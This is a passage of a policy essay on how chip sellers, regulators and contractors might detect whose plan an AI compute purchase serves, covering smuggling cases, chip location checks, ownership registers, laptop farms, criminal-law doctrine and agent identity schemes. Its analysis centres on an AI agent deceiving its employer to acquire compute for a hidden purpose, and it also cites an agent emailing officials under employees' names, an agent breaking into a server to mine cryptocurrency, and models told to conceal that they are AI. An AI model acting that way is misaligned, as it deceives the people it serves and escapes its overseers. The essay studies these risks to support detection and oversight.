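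EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real machines had already left and the inspectors had counted non-working copies. According to the indictment, CFO Dive reports, the defendants set out thousands of these copies. EconoTimes adds that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer, and that Sun posed as a law firm's assistant while answering questions at a later government inspection.

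The inspectors were checking whether the servers existed, which should be easier than finding out why somebody wanted them. Switching some of the servers on would have been a better check.

The Tampa case looks easier to catch. The intermediary, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. A seller who asked why an estate agency with no sales wanted AI chips might have stopped the order. The Justice Department also says millions of dollars for the scheme arrived from China, and source-of-funds checks are meant to detect such transfers.

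In a Los Angeles case, by contrast, EconoTimes reports that shipments for Malaysia or Singapore left with papers that appeared valid, when neither destination required a licence. The new licence rule closes that gap. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) also alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries in the San Gabriel case. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips entered China.

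#### How investigators found out

There is little sign that a routine customer check exposed any of these schemes, though indictments seldom explain how investigators first heard of them. Part of the evidence against Sun is a recording from December 2025. In the Tampa case, officers intercepted later shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

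Congress has also considered rewarding whistleblowers who give credible information about chip smuggling. The Senate passed a bill to do this, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026 (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Rewards could work well against smugglers, who need helpers who know at least part of the scheme. But if an AI had misled everyone in a company about the reason for buying more chips, no employee would know there was anything to report.

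Sellers can be wrong about customers for a long time, because even an honest belief about a customer is only as reliable as the seller's checks. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, says Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. He says this is also true of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American lawmakers are asking about. Nvidia says it is investigating, and no prosecution of Megaspeed is publicly known.

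### Checking where a chip is

Counting boxes is a poor way to find chips, so several lawmakers want chips to provide proof of their location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a timed message as the most promising method. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature that no other chip can make, and the server times the reply.

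Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in mainland China, which is nearly twice as far away. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, and a non-working copy could not answer at all.

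CSET thinks this would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads to follow up in person. It also says the shortcomings have received too little attention. Because chips change hands, it recommends that one organisation track where each chip is supposed to be, and that an independent body run the servers.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, days after the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It was not yet law in mid-November, when senators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The main American chip industry association had called its demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates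 Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster as saying Nvidia's staff told him the company could meet them.

Nvidia has since begun something similar on its own. According to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of its products.

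Critics raise two main objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the added features. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't show how it is used, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

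The second objection is hard to answer if the aim is to learn whose plan a chip serves. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what models it trains or what data it handles. That is a good reply to people worried about privacy, but it also means the software would correctly locate the chips in the warehouse without showing whose plan they served.

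### Companies and their owners

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required an estimated 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, along with American owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and the public cannot see what they file.

American banks must still ask each corporate customer who owns it. But the exemption removed a record that a bank or investigator could have compared with the customer's answer.

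Britain is stricter. Since 2016, most British companies have had to name the people with significant control over them in a register that anyone can search for free. This covers anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who has significant influence in some other way. In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and these controllers to prove their identity, with existing ones phased in over the following year.

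European Union countries also keep registers of company owners. In 2022 the EU's highest court ended general public access to them, ruling that it intruded too far on owners' privacy. Authorities and banks can still use the registers, and so can people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Common EU rules that apply from July 2027 set the usual threshold for counting as an owner at a 25% stake.

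In Britain, a chip seller supplying the warehouse company could look up the people who control it in a few minutes and phone one of them. In most American states, the seller would have to ask the company who controls it.

A seller also cannot tell much about what a company will do next from a list of its owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of US-based companies with owners in China, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A seller who knew the owners would have had reason to ask more questions, but would not have learned who would get the chips next.

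The British and American laws both cover control as well as ownership, but their forms are designed for people. If an AI ran a company in practice, its director could not register the AI and would enter a human's name, probably their own, and that entry would be legally correct.

### When every answer is true

A KYC check establishes whether a real, lawful person or company is behind a purchase, but not who decided that the purchase was necessary. For most of the history of banking, nobody had much reason to ask, because the owner or one of the owner's employees had made that decision.

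Suppose an AI agent at the warehouse company exaggerated the need for computing power to get spare machines for a purpose of its own. The director who signed the order has a valid passport. The company is registered, its owner is respectable and has no criminal record, and the money came from selling furniture. The director believes the machines will forecast sales, and says so. Later monitoring shows a hall of AI chips running AI workloads.

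Every answer about identity, ownership and money is true. The stated use is false, but the director believes it, so there would be no nervousness, evasive replies or forged papers to alert the checker.

In the smuggling cases, somebody knew the papers were false or the buyer was not the real customer. Investigators could find that person, record them or offer them a deal. Even so, prosecutors believe $2.5 billion of servers got through. If an AI agent misled its own employer, there might be no human who knew the truth.

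KYC checks would still stop many AI agents that had escaped their owners and were trying to rent machines under an invented name, and they give investigators a person to question. But a passed check is very weak evidence that a human understood and approved the purpose of a purchase, because companies with and without an unauthorised plan would pass at nearly the same rate.

### Asking who decides

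One remedy would be for sellers to ask who decided on a purchase as well as who owns the buyer. A seller would learn more by asking which person could have refused the order, and what that person looked at besides an AI's recommendation, than by asking whether an AI helped with the decision. Most large companies could soon answer yes to that last question.

The question is easy to add to a form but harder to put into practice, because decisions in large companies pass through committees, and a busy purchasing department would write a standard paragraph and paste it into every order.

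Companies would also object that their reasons for buying chips are confidential, particularly when the seller is a cloud company with its own AI products. The seller would not need to read those reasons, because an auditor or the buyer's bank could examine them and confirm to the seller that a responsible person had reviewed the decision. This would add a fee and some delay, which a buyer spending $38 million can bear more easily than one spending $380.

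A stronger check would have the buyer name a person who can explain what the machines are for, and have the seller talk to that person. A short conversation could cover how busy the buyer's current machines are, what the new ones will run in the first month, and who can start a job on them.

A director who had only read the AI's summary might struggle with the second or third question. But a well-briefed director could repeat a false explanation fluently, so the seller should also ask for evidence that did not come from the AI. Mona emailed Stockholm's licensing officials under employees' names, which is a reason for the seller to call the named person on a phone number it found independently.

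For a large order, an hour of two people's time is a trivial burden. Staff may reasonably object that a leak of their names from a supplier's files could expose them to fraud, or that they could be blamed for their managers' decision. Sellers could address most of these concerns by using only work contact details, deleting them after a set period and insisting on somebody senior enough to cancel the order.

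This seems the most useful of the proposed remedies because it may lead someone inside the company to look at the machines. The director would have to get the answers before the call, even if the seller never understood them.

### Identifying the agent to the seller

Payment companies and identity firms have begun to discuss "know your agent" checks. An agent would give the seller a signed credential identifying itself, its maker and whoever is responsible for it. Visa already vets shopping agents in roughly this way, and a payment mandate can also record what the user allowed. A cloud company could refuse orders from agents without a credential, or ask for a human when an agent places a large order.

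Somebody has to vet the agents, keep the list current and cancel credentials after a theft or a serious failure. Large AI companies can easily pay for this, but a student who built an agent at home might be shut out, along with users of free software such as the program that ran Cass. A cheap basic credential for small purchases would reduce this problem.

The privacy objection is stronger for an agent's credential than for a named director. If an agent shows the same credential everywhere, sellers could combine their records and learn what its user buys, reads and plans. The agent could show each seller a different identifier that only the issuer could link to the others. The issuer could require a court order before linking them, but users would have to trust the issuer.

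Credentials would help most when an agent places orders itself. For instance, they would have shown Luna's suppliers that they were dealing with an AI. They would not help if an AI advised a director to buy six racks and the director placed the order, because the seller would deal only with a human and no rule about agents would apply.

### Reviewing only large purchases

Questioning every cloud customer closely would be very expensive, so most proposals exempt customers below some threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set provisional thresholds for reporting foreign customers who trained AI models. The model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and be trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

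An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A 2-megawatt hall with 1,000 H100s would be a hundredth of that size. At a realistic 40% of its top speed, it would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The thresholds were reasonable for finding people training the largest models, but they would have missed the warehouse hall.

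A threshold of 1,000 chips would trigger a review of the hall, but also of many ordinary startups and universities. Each review would take staff time and might delay an urgent project. Each seller also knows only its own sales, so a regulator would need reports from every seller to work out a customer's total. Customers would object that a database of these reports would reveal their business plans and attract thieves. Sellers could limit the harm by reporting only a company number and a quantity, and keeping the customer's explanation of how it will use the chips in their own files.

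Sellers could also start a review when a customer's use jumps, whatever its size. Cloud companies already measure use for billing, so they would not have to collect new data. Growth is common in AI, so most of these reviews would find nothing wrong, but they could be brief. If a furniture company that had rented 20 chips for two years suddenly asked for 400, a short phone call might reveal that its finance director had not heard about the request.

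## People who unknowingly served a hidden principal: past cases and the law

Criminals and sanctioned governments have long needed ordinary people to accept deliveries, open bank accounts or lend an address. Some helpers knew little about who they were working for, and court records show how investigators found a few of them. Settled law covers people who carry out a crime without knowing it, but it assumes that a human gave the orders.

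### A house with 90 laptops

American sanctions bar nearly all business with North Korea. To earn money anyway, thousands of North Korean IT workers get remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities. The UN estimates that this raises up to $600 million a year, according to *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). Employers usually post a laptop to a new remote employee, so the workers need someone in the United States to receive it, plug it in and let them control it from abroad. A home full of these machines is called a laptop farm.

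Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for about three years. AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies* reports that she was living in a trailer in Minnesota without running water when a company contacted her online. According to Joe Hooper, an FBI agent, she did badly on a coding test, and the company instead offered her a job as the face of its North American branch. She set up laptops, handled paperwork and let some of the workers' wages pass through her bank account.

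The scheme involved 309 American companies, 68 stolen identities and more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). When the FBI searched Chapman's home in October 2023, it seized more than 90 laptops, which she had organised with notes listing the company and identity for each. She charged $176,850 in fees over the whole period, or about $59,000 a year. That is an ordinary salary, so the pay alone would not have made her suspicious.

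She told the FBI she had no idea that North Korea was involved. This may be true, but she wrote in an email quoted by AARP that she wanted to stop and "could go to federal prison". Gerut reports that she also deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned of the search. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. For those charges, it was enough that she knew about the fraud, even if she didn't know which country she was helping.

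The employers' automatic checks had not helped. Heith Janke, head of the FBI's Phoenix office, explains in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that the companies' logs showed a US internet address. The logs were correct, because the laptops were in Arizona.

One company eventually reviewed its hiring and noticed that an employee's addresses did not match and that the employee had two LinkedIn profiles, one of them superficial. It contacted the FBI. Hooper says investigators then found that the employee's equipment had gone to an address the employee had never given, along with many other devices. Each employer had seen only its own laptop. The delivery records connected the laptops, but the FBI had no reason to look at those records until one employer complained.

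### What other helpers knew

Minh Vong worked in a nail salon in Maryland and held 13 remote IT jobs, but people in China did the work. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that a man calling himself William James approached Vong through a mobile game. Vong told the FBI that James had said Vong could "legally" make money by getting the jobs and handing over access to his computer.

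At one company in Virginia, a senior developer interviewed somebody who was using Vong's name. Vong himself then showed the chief executive his driving licence and passport in a later online interview. The company took screenshots of both men but apparently did not compare them. It put Vong on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, applied for a security clearance for him, learned that he might have another job, and fired him. The chief executive showed Vong's picture to the developer only after the firing, and the developer said it was not the man he had interviewed or the one who attended the daily meetings.

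The identity check had correctly confirmed that the passport was genuine and belonged to the man holding it, but it could not show who would do the work.

Two Justice Department announcements from 2026 describe four more helpers. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months, according to *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other hosts, according to *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. He and Zhenxing Wang also set up shell companies to make the overseas workers look like employees of American firms.

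| Helper | Duration | Scale | What the helper knew | What exposed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | About 3 years | 309 American companies, $17 million | That it was illegal, at least later on | An employer's review, then delivery records |
| Minh Vong | 2021 to 2024 | 13 companies, $970,000 | That other people did his jobs | A security clearance application, at one employer |
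| Matthew Knoot | About 13 months | At least 4 companies, $250,000 | That laptops came to his home for an "Andrew M." | An FBI search; original tip not public |
| Erick Prince | About 4 years | More than 64 companies, $943,000 | That the workers were abroad and using false identities | Not stated |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | About 3 years | More than 100 companies, $5 million | Kejia Wang knew that one contact was North Korean | FBI searches; original tip not public |

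None of these people was wholly unwitting, partly because prosecutors charge helpers they can prove knew something, so those who knew nothing rarely appear in court records. But the Justice Department says the schemes use "witting and unwitting third parties". Chapman became so busy that she hired two assistants, and what she told them is not public.

No helper in the table is known to have reported a scheme. People who are paid for work they half suspect is illegal have good reasons to stay quiet.

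### Money mules and parcel mules

A money mule receives stolen money in a bank account and passes it on. A parcel mule receives and forwards goods bought with stolen card details. Recruiters find many mules through adverts for work at home, with titles such as "payment processor" or "shipping assistant". The FBI divides money mules into people who do not know they are part of a crime, people who ignore obvious warning signs, and people who take part deliberately. Someone who starts in the first group can move into the second by continuing after a bank clerk's warning. American authorities send suspected mules warning letters, which make it much harder for them to plead ignorance later.

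Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated an operation in late 2021 that identified more than 18,000 money mules and led to about 1,800 arrests. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) examined parcel mules using records from the websites that ran the schemes. One operation had shipped nearly 6,000 packages in nine months. Organisers typically dropped mules after about a month, shortly before their first wages were due.

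Gig platforms had similar problems when the customers were people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research finding that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk or solving CAPTCHAs.

Mules tend to be discovered because somebody loses money and complains, such as a cardholder who disputes a charge or a fraud victim who calls the bank. Banks also use software to look for accounts that receive large sums and send nearly all of it on within hours.

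Laptop farms could last for years because most employers did not know they had lost anything. Some were getting good software for their money. Clark Flynt-Barr of AARP, who used to work at a cryptocurrency investigations company, says that some employers were shocked to learn that a capable employee was a criminal. An unauthorised compute plan would probably resemble a laptop farm in this respect, because nobody outside has a reason to complain if the contractors are paid and the machines work.

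### Where the comparison with an AI breaks down

The North Korean schemes show that a hidden principal can divide work among people who each see a small part of it. Robert McMillan, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told AARP that different people might send the applications, attend the interview and write the code. Fortune reports that North Korean workers have also posed as engineers, architects and heating and cooling specialists, and used AI to produce blueprints and municipal approvals. The hidden party in those cases supplied the drawings, whereas an AI with a building project would be the customer, but the cases still suggest that people in construction don't always know whom they are dealing with.

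A laptop farm needs a false identity for each job, a weakness that an AI inside a lawful company would not share. Both checks known to have worked found a contradiction in someone's story. In Chapman's case, employers could compare the address on a form with the address on a parcel. If an AI overstated a company's need for servers, the company's name and delivery address would both be correct.

Chapman could also see the whole pattern in one room, since shelves of laptops with different people's names on them are plainly odd. But an electrician who looked carefully around a server hall would find only ordinary cabling that matched the drawings.

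As with chip smuggling, some people in the North Korean schemes knew whom they served. Kejia Wang, for example, had travelled to China to discuss the scheme. In an AI's plan, it might be that none of the people involved would know.

The known cases may also be unusual because they are the ones investigators discovered. A scheme with better records might still be running.

### Innocent agency and wilful blindness

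In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person who carries out a crime for someone else without the knowledge that would make them guilty. The law treats the innocent agent as an instrument and the person who directed them as the one who committed the crime.

Krook illustrates this with the old English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, while his wife, who did not know about the poison, was not guilty. Under a similar rule in American federal law, someone who wilfully causes another person to carry out a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves.

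A mistaken belief can also protect a person from criminal liability. Krook's example is *Cogan and Leak* (1976), in which Leak led his drunken friend Cogan to believe that Leak's wife consented to sex when she did not. A jury convicted Cogan of rape (Krook writes, incorrectly, that prosecutors did not charge him), but the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction while upholding Leak's. An innocent agent can therefore be tried and even convicted before a court accepts their innocence.

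The law does not excuse people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A parcel mule who suspects that the goods are stolen, and avoids reading the labels for that reason, could meet that test.

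English law also requires a helper to know the essential facts of the crime, according to a 1950 judgment that Krook cites. These need not include who is in charge. Someone in Chapman's position can be guilty without learning whom the money was for. An electrician who never asks whether the customer uses an AI is not wilfully blind to a crime, because nothing about the job suggests one.

### When an AI gives the orders

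Under innocent agency, the guilt falls on the person who gave the orders. Krook asks what happens if an AI gave them, since an AI has no legal personality and the law does not recognize it as having a mind that can intend a crime. He calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by a machine whose makers could not have foreseen or controlled what it did.

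In one of the three scenarios in Krook's introduction, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on Fiverr to register a company and organise meetings. The user is horrified, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers may not know that the business is illegal, so possibly nobody is guilty. Krook also gives a real example of an agent going beyond its instructions, though it hired no workers. By his account, an Alibaba agent broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

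In another scenario, the user is anonymous. Investigators cannot tell whether the agent obeyed that user or acted on its own, and the hired worker may be the only human they can identify. Krook warns that this gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. He adds that the worker might have useful evidence, such as a message in which the agent admitted it was departing from its user's instructions.

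In the third, a user starts a team of agents that give work to other agents and eventually to people. Krook compares this to a terrorist organisation whose cells do not know about one another. The user may be too far removed from the final act to have intended or foreseen it.

In the body of the paper, Krook adds a user who deliberately employs an AI to commit a crime, and a group of users with no clear leader. He considers the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the worker in each of the five scenarios. Of these 20 cases, he finds clear liability in one and no liability in nine. The other ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected. The count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine are the AI, which Krook does not want to prosecute. A gap exists only if everybody in a scenario escapes liability. The pyramid scheme is a convincing example if the workers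 did not know what they were involved in.

### Krook's proposed reforms

Krook argues against making AI agents themselves criminally responsible. Punishing one copy would achieve little if the user could start another, and punishing a whole model would affect copies that had done nothing wrong.

For users, he proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. Under strict liability, a person can be responsible without having intended harm or been careless. He compares an agent's user to the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous, who in Britain must pay for the damage it does. He concedes that a user may have had no warning if the agent had never misbehaved before. That excuse is weaker after the incidents of July 2026, at least for someone who gives an agent money and removes its safeguards. Users can also set spending limits and require approvals, so the threat of liability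 could change what they do.

He would also create offences for knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. He acknowledges that researchers sometimes do this to find faults, so such an offence would need an exception for them.

Krook applies to developers an Australian legal idea called systems intentionality, which lets courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A developer that released agents without proper testing could then count as reckless even if no individual manager intended harm. He also favours strict liability for AI that endangers society as a whole, modelled on rules for chemical manufacturers.

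#### Strict liability for workers

The paper is less consistent about the people whom agents hire. Its introduction and conclusion propose strict liability for these workers too, again for risks that are common knowledge. The chapter on workers proposes a milder rule, under which they would be criminally liable if they knew the essential facts. It also suggests that they may come to owe a duty of reasonable care. For example, if an AI asked a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, the worker would have to make enquiries first.

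The stricter version has some merit. Mehta and Deshkumar count "plausible deniability" among the advantages that a site like RentAHuman offers criminals, because workers see only the task. If ignorance were no defence, workers would ask more questions, and platforms might have to answer them to keep their workers.

But Krook's own example of a planned attack shows why this would be unfair. An agent divides the preparation into legal errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sports event, and gives each to a different worker. The worker who buys a ticket could not discover the plan, however careful they were. Unlike a chemical manufacturer, which can inspect its tanks, the worker can't inspect the other errands. The worker could ask what the ticket is for, but the agent could make up a reason.

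Strict liability might make hidden plans harder to discover. A worker who realised halfway through a job that something was wrong would already be liable and have a reason to delete their messages. A worker with a clear legal right to stop, report the problem and keep the wages already earned would be much more useful to investigators.

A duty of care fits the past cases better. Chapman did not need to see the whole scheme to know she should not fill in federal forms in other people's names. A parcel mule can reasonably ask why a company wants its goods sent to a private home and then posted abroad. The duty could also be heavier for a general contractor, which has lawyers and sees the full drawings, than for someone who earns $25 for taking a photograph.

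#### Building a data centre is not a crime

All of this assumes that there is a crime. Building a data centre, buying chips and hiring electricians are normally lawful. If an AI persuades a company to build a data hall the company does not need, the workers are not innocent agents in the legal sense, because nobody has committed an offence through them.

A crime might occur elsewhere in the plan, for example if someone lied to a lender or the finished machines attacked other computers. But fraud generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false, and a director who repeated an AI's forecast in good faith would not know that. The company could still sue the AI's supplier or dismiss the managers who had failed to check. A prosecutor, however, might never have grounds to open a case, and investigators would then have no search warrants or access to records like those that led to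 Chapman.

### Duties to disclose that an AI is involved

Some laws already require people to be told that they are dealing with an AI, even if no crime is involved. The broadest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

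Article 50 is not limited to consumers, so a builder in Stockholm who exchanged emails with an agent would probably be covered. Mona emailed the city's licensing officials under employees' names months before the duty applied, but the same emails would be hard to reconcile with it today.

American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A sale of building services could count, but the law covers public websites and apps, so it may not cover private emails. It also requires intent to deceive, which is hard to prove if the owner did not know what the agent was writing. Utah's and Maine's disclosure rules mainly protect consumers, and a contractor who sells work to an AI's owner is not the consumer.

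Hiring laws have similar limits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to notify candidates before using certain automated tools to assess them, and Illinois has had a broader notice rule since January 2026. Both concern employment. California, where Luna chose not to mention in its job advert that it was an AI, will go further in January 2027. Privacy rules will then require larger businesses to give notice before using automated systems for certain important decisions, including offering work to independent contractors, but not contracts between two companies.

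| Rule | Does it cover a building contractor? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Probably, if its staff deal directly with an AI |
| California's bot law | Perhaps on a website, but probably not by email |
| Utah's and Maine's consumer rules | Not when the contractor is the seller |
| New York City's and Illinois's hiring rules | No, unless the person is applying for a job |
| California's automated decision rules, from January 2027 | Possibly a self-employed tradesperson, but not a company |
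| Gig platforms' own rules | Only for work arranged through the platform |

Rules vary by platform. General freelance platforms usually forbid customers from using a false identity, but a real customer can give an agent the password to a genuine account. RentAHuman labels its customers, but unreliably. If an agent finds a contractor through a search engine and contacts them by email, the contractor has no platform to complain to.

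Even under Article 50, the builder in Stockholm would learn only that an AI was writing, because the article does not require the AI's owner to identify themselves or explain the project. The article would not apply if a human director had sent the emails on an AI's advice.

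## How to tell whose plan a project serves

A builder who knows that an AI is writing the emails still has to find out whose plan the project serves. This requires answering four questions. Is an AI directing the work? Who is the principal? Did a responsible human approve the plan? Did that human understand the plan's purpose from any source besides the AI?

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds the evidence | What a false answer looks like |
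|---|---|---|---|
| Is an AI directing the work? | Drafts, messages and account records that show who chose the size, suppliers and dates | The customer and the company that runs the AI | An employee's name on emails that software wrote and sent |
| Who is the principal? | Contracts, ownership records and the word of someone with authority over the project | The customer, its bank and company registers | A director who cannot say where the instructions come from |
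| Did a responsible human approve the plan? | A dated decision by someone able to refuse, covering cost, size, control and use | The board or whoever holds the budget | A real signature on a different or much smaller plan |
| Did that human understand the purpose independently? | A measurement, customer order or estimate that did not come from the AI | Engineers, sales staff and the board | A fluent explanation in which every figure came from the AI |

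A project can do well on some of these and badly on others. An AI directs the work at Andon Market, but the owners approved the shop and know what it is for, so the plan is authorised. AI direction will become an even weaker reason for suspicion as more companies use agents to plan their purchases.

### Finding out whether an AI is in charge

The easiest method is to ask. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that works by asking six AI models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different sets of background instructions. Ten repeats of each combination produced 7,000 written exchanges per model.

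When the instructions only told a model to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AIs nearly every time. Giving the model a simple role, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to under half for most of them. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was an AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate slightly, but it stayed below 25%.

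The test covered only single questions in English, and the models are now old. But if newer models behave similarly, a contractor would learn almost nothing from a client's denial that it is an AI, though an admission would be useful. A human client would always deny being an AI, and an AI ordered to hide would fail to disclose it more than 98.5% of the time, so a denial lowers the odds that the client is such an AI by less than 1.5%.

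Most other warning signs fit any secretive client, since lawful developers also use code names, new companies and nondisclosure agreements, and some dislike phone calls. A few signs point more specifically to software. The client may answer long technical questions within a minute at any hour, write to a dozen contractors at once, confidently contradict what it said last week, or overlook practical details such as a delivery driver needing a key. But a disorganised human with a good AI assistant could do all of this too, so these signs suggest only that an AI writes the messages.

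Better evidence of AI direction is usually inside the customer's organisation. If the 2-megawatt figure first appeared in an AI's forecast, and no employee had asked for more machines before then, the idea probably came from the AI. AI direction is also more likely if managers approved every figure unchanged and nobody remembers an argument about any of them.

### Following instructions back to a person

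To find the principal, an investigator can start with whoever received the last instruction and work backwards. An electrician, for example, can name the contractor, who can name the company that signed the contract and the account that sends the drawings. The investigator then asks the company who controls that account and who told it to order the work, and repeats these questions with each person named.

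The trace succeeds if it reaches a human who could have refused and who confirms what they ordered, and fails if it ends at a company name, a shared mailbox or a director who signs whatever arrives. The investigator should also reach each person through contact details found independently, because an agent can write under a real employee's name, as Mona did.

Tracing the plan behind a project takes longer if agents have passed the work to other agents. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Wijk and colleagues could only partly reconstruct who had asked whom to do what. A builder who suspected something wouldn't have the access or the time.

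Technical standards do not fully solve this yet. Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets websites check an agent's digital signature, and its working group adopted a protocol draft in September 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how websites and agents might agree on terms, points out that Web Bot Auth still has no format for recording that one party has delegated a task to another and within what limits.

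### Giving agents traceable identities

In early 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposing a separate ID for each instance of an AI, which is roughly one user's continuous session with it, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. The ID would include or link to information such as past incidents. It would also link to the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

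Those links could make an investigation much easier. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent sets up several other agents to make the calls, perhaps through different AI companies. The phone company records each caller's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from separate calls to the agent and user behind them. Similar links could connect a photograph of a field with a request for a quote on transformers, even if the photographer and the supplier had never heard of each other.

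Someone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody has altered it, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures can establish much of this, but they don't help if the issuer is careless about what it vouches for. The links can also break when a user moves work between sessions by hand. Chan and colleagues recommend against treating IDs as conclusive evidence, partly because someone could misuse an innocent person's ID.

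An ID is most useful here if it leads to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which connects an agent to a human or company that can answer for its actions. The paper also warns that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checking, and research cited in the paper found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

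*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed public information on 30 leading AI agents at the end of 2025 and found that few had traceable identities. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six looked to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser. The index found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30. Agents released since then may do better.

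Published work supports the principle. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, that agents cannot transfer, and that companies recheck when the underlying model changes. Under the last rule, a company would have rechecked Mona's credentials when Andon Labs moved it from Gemini to GPT.

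The details are less settled. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a discussion paper from the American standards agency NIST, asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to know whether these systems would work at scale.

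Even a reliable ID would answer only part of the question. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's verified identity, just as a bot can use a person's login, so the identity does not prove that a language model is involved. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that if someone can fake an agent's identity, the recipient of an email cannot tell which system sent it, which is a problem for disclosure laws. An ID that correctly names the furniture company's finance director would still not show whether the director knew what the machines were for.

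### Explaining the project without the AI

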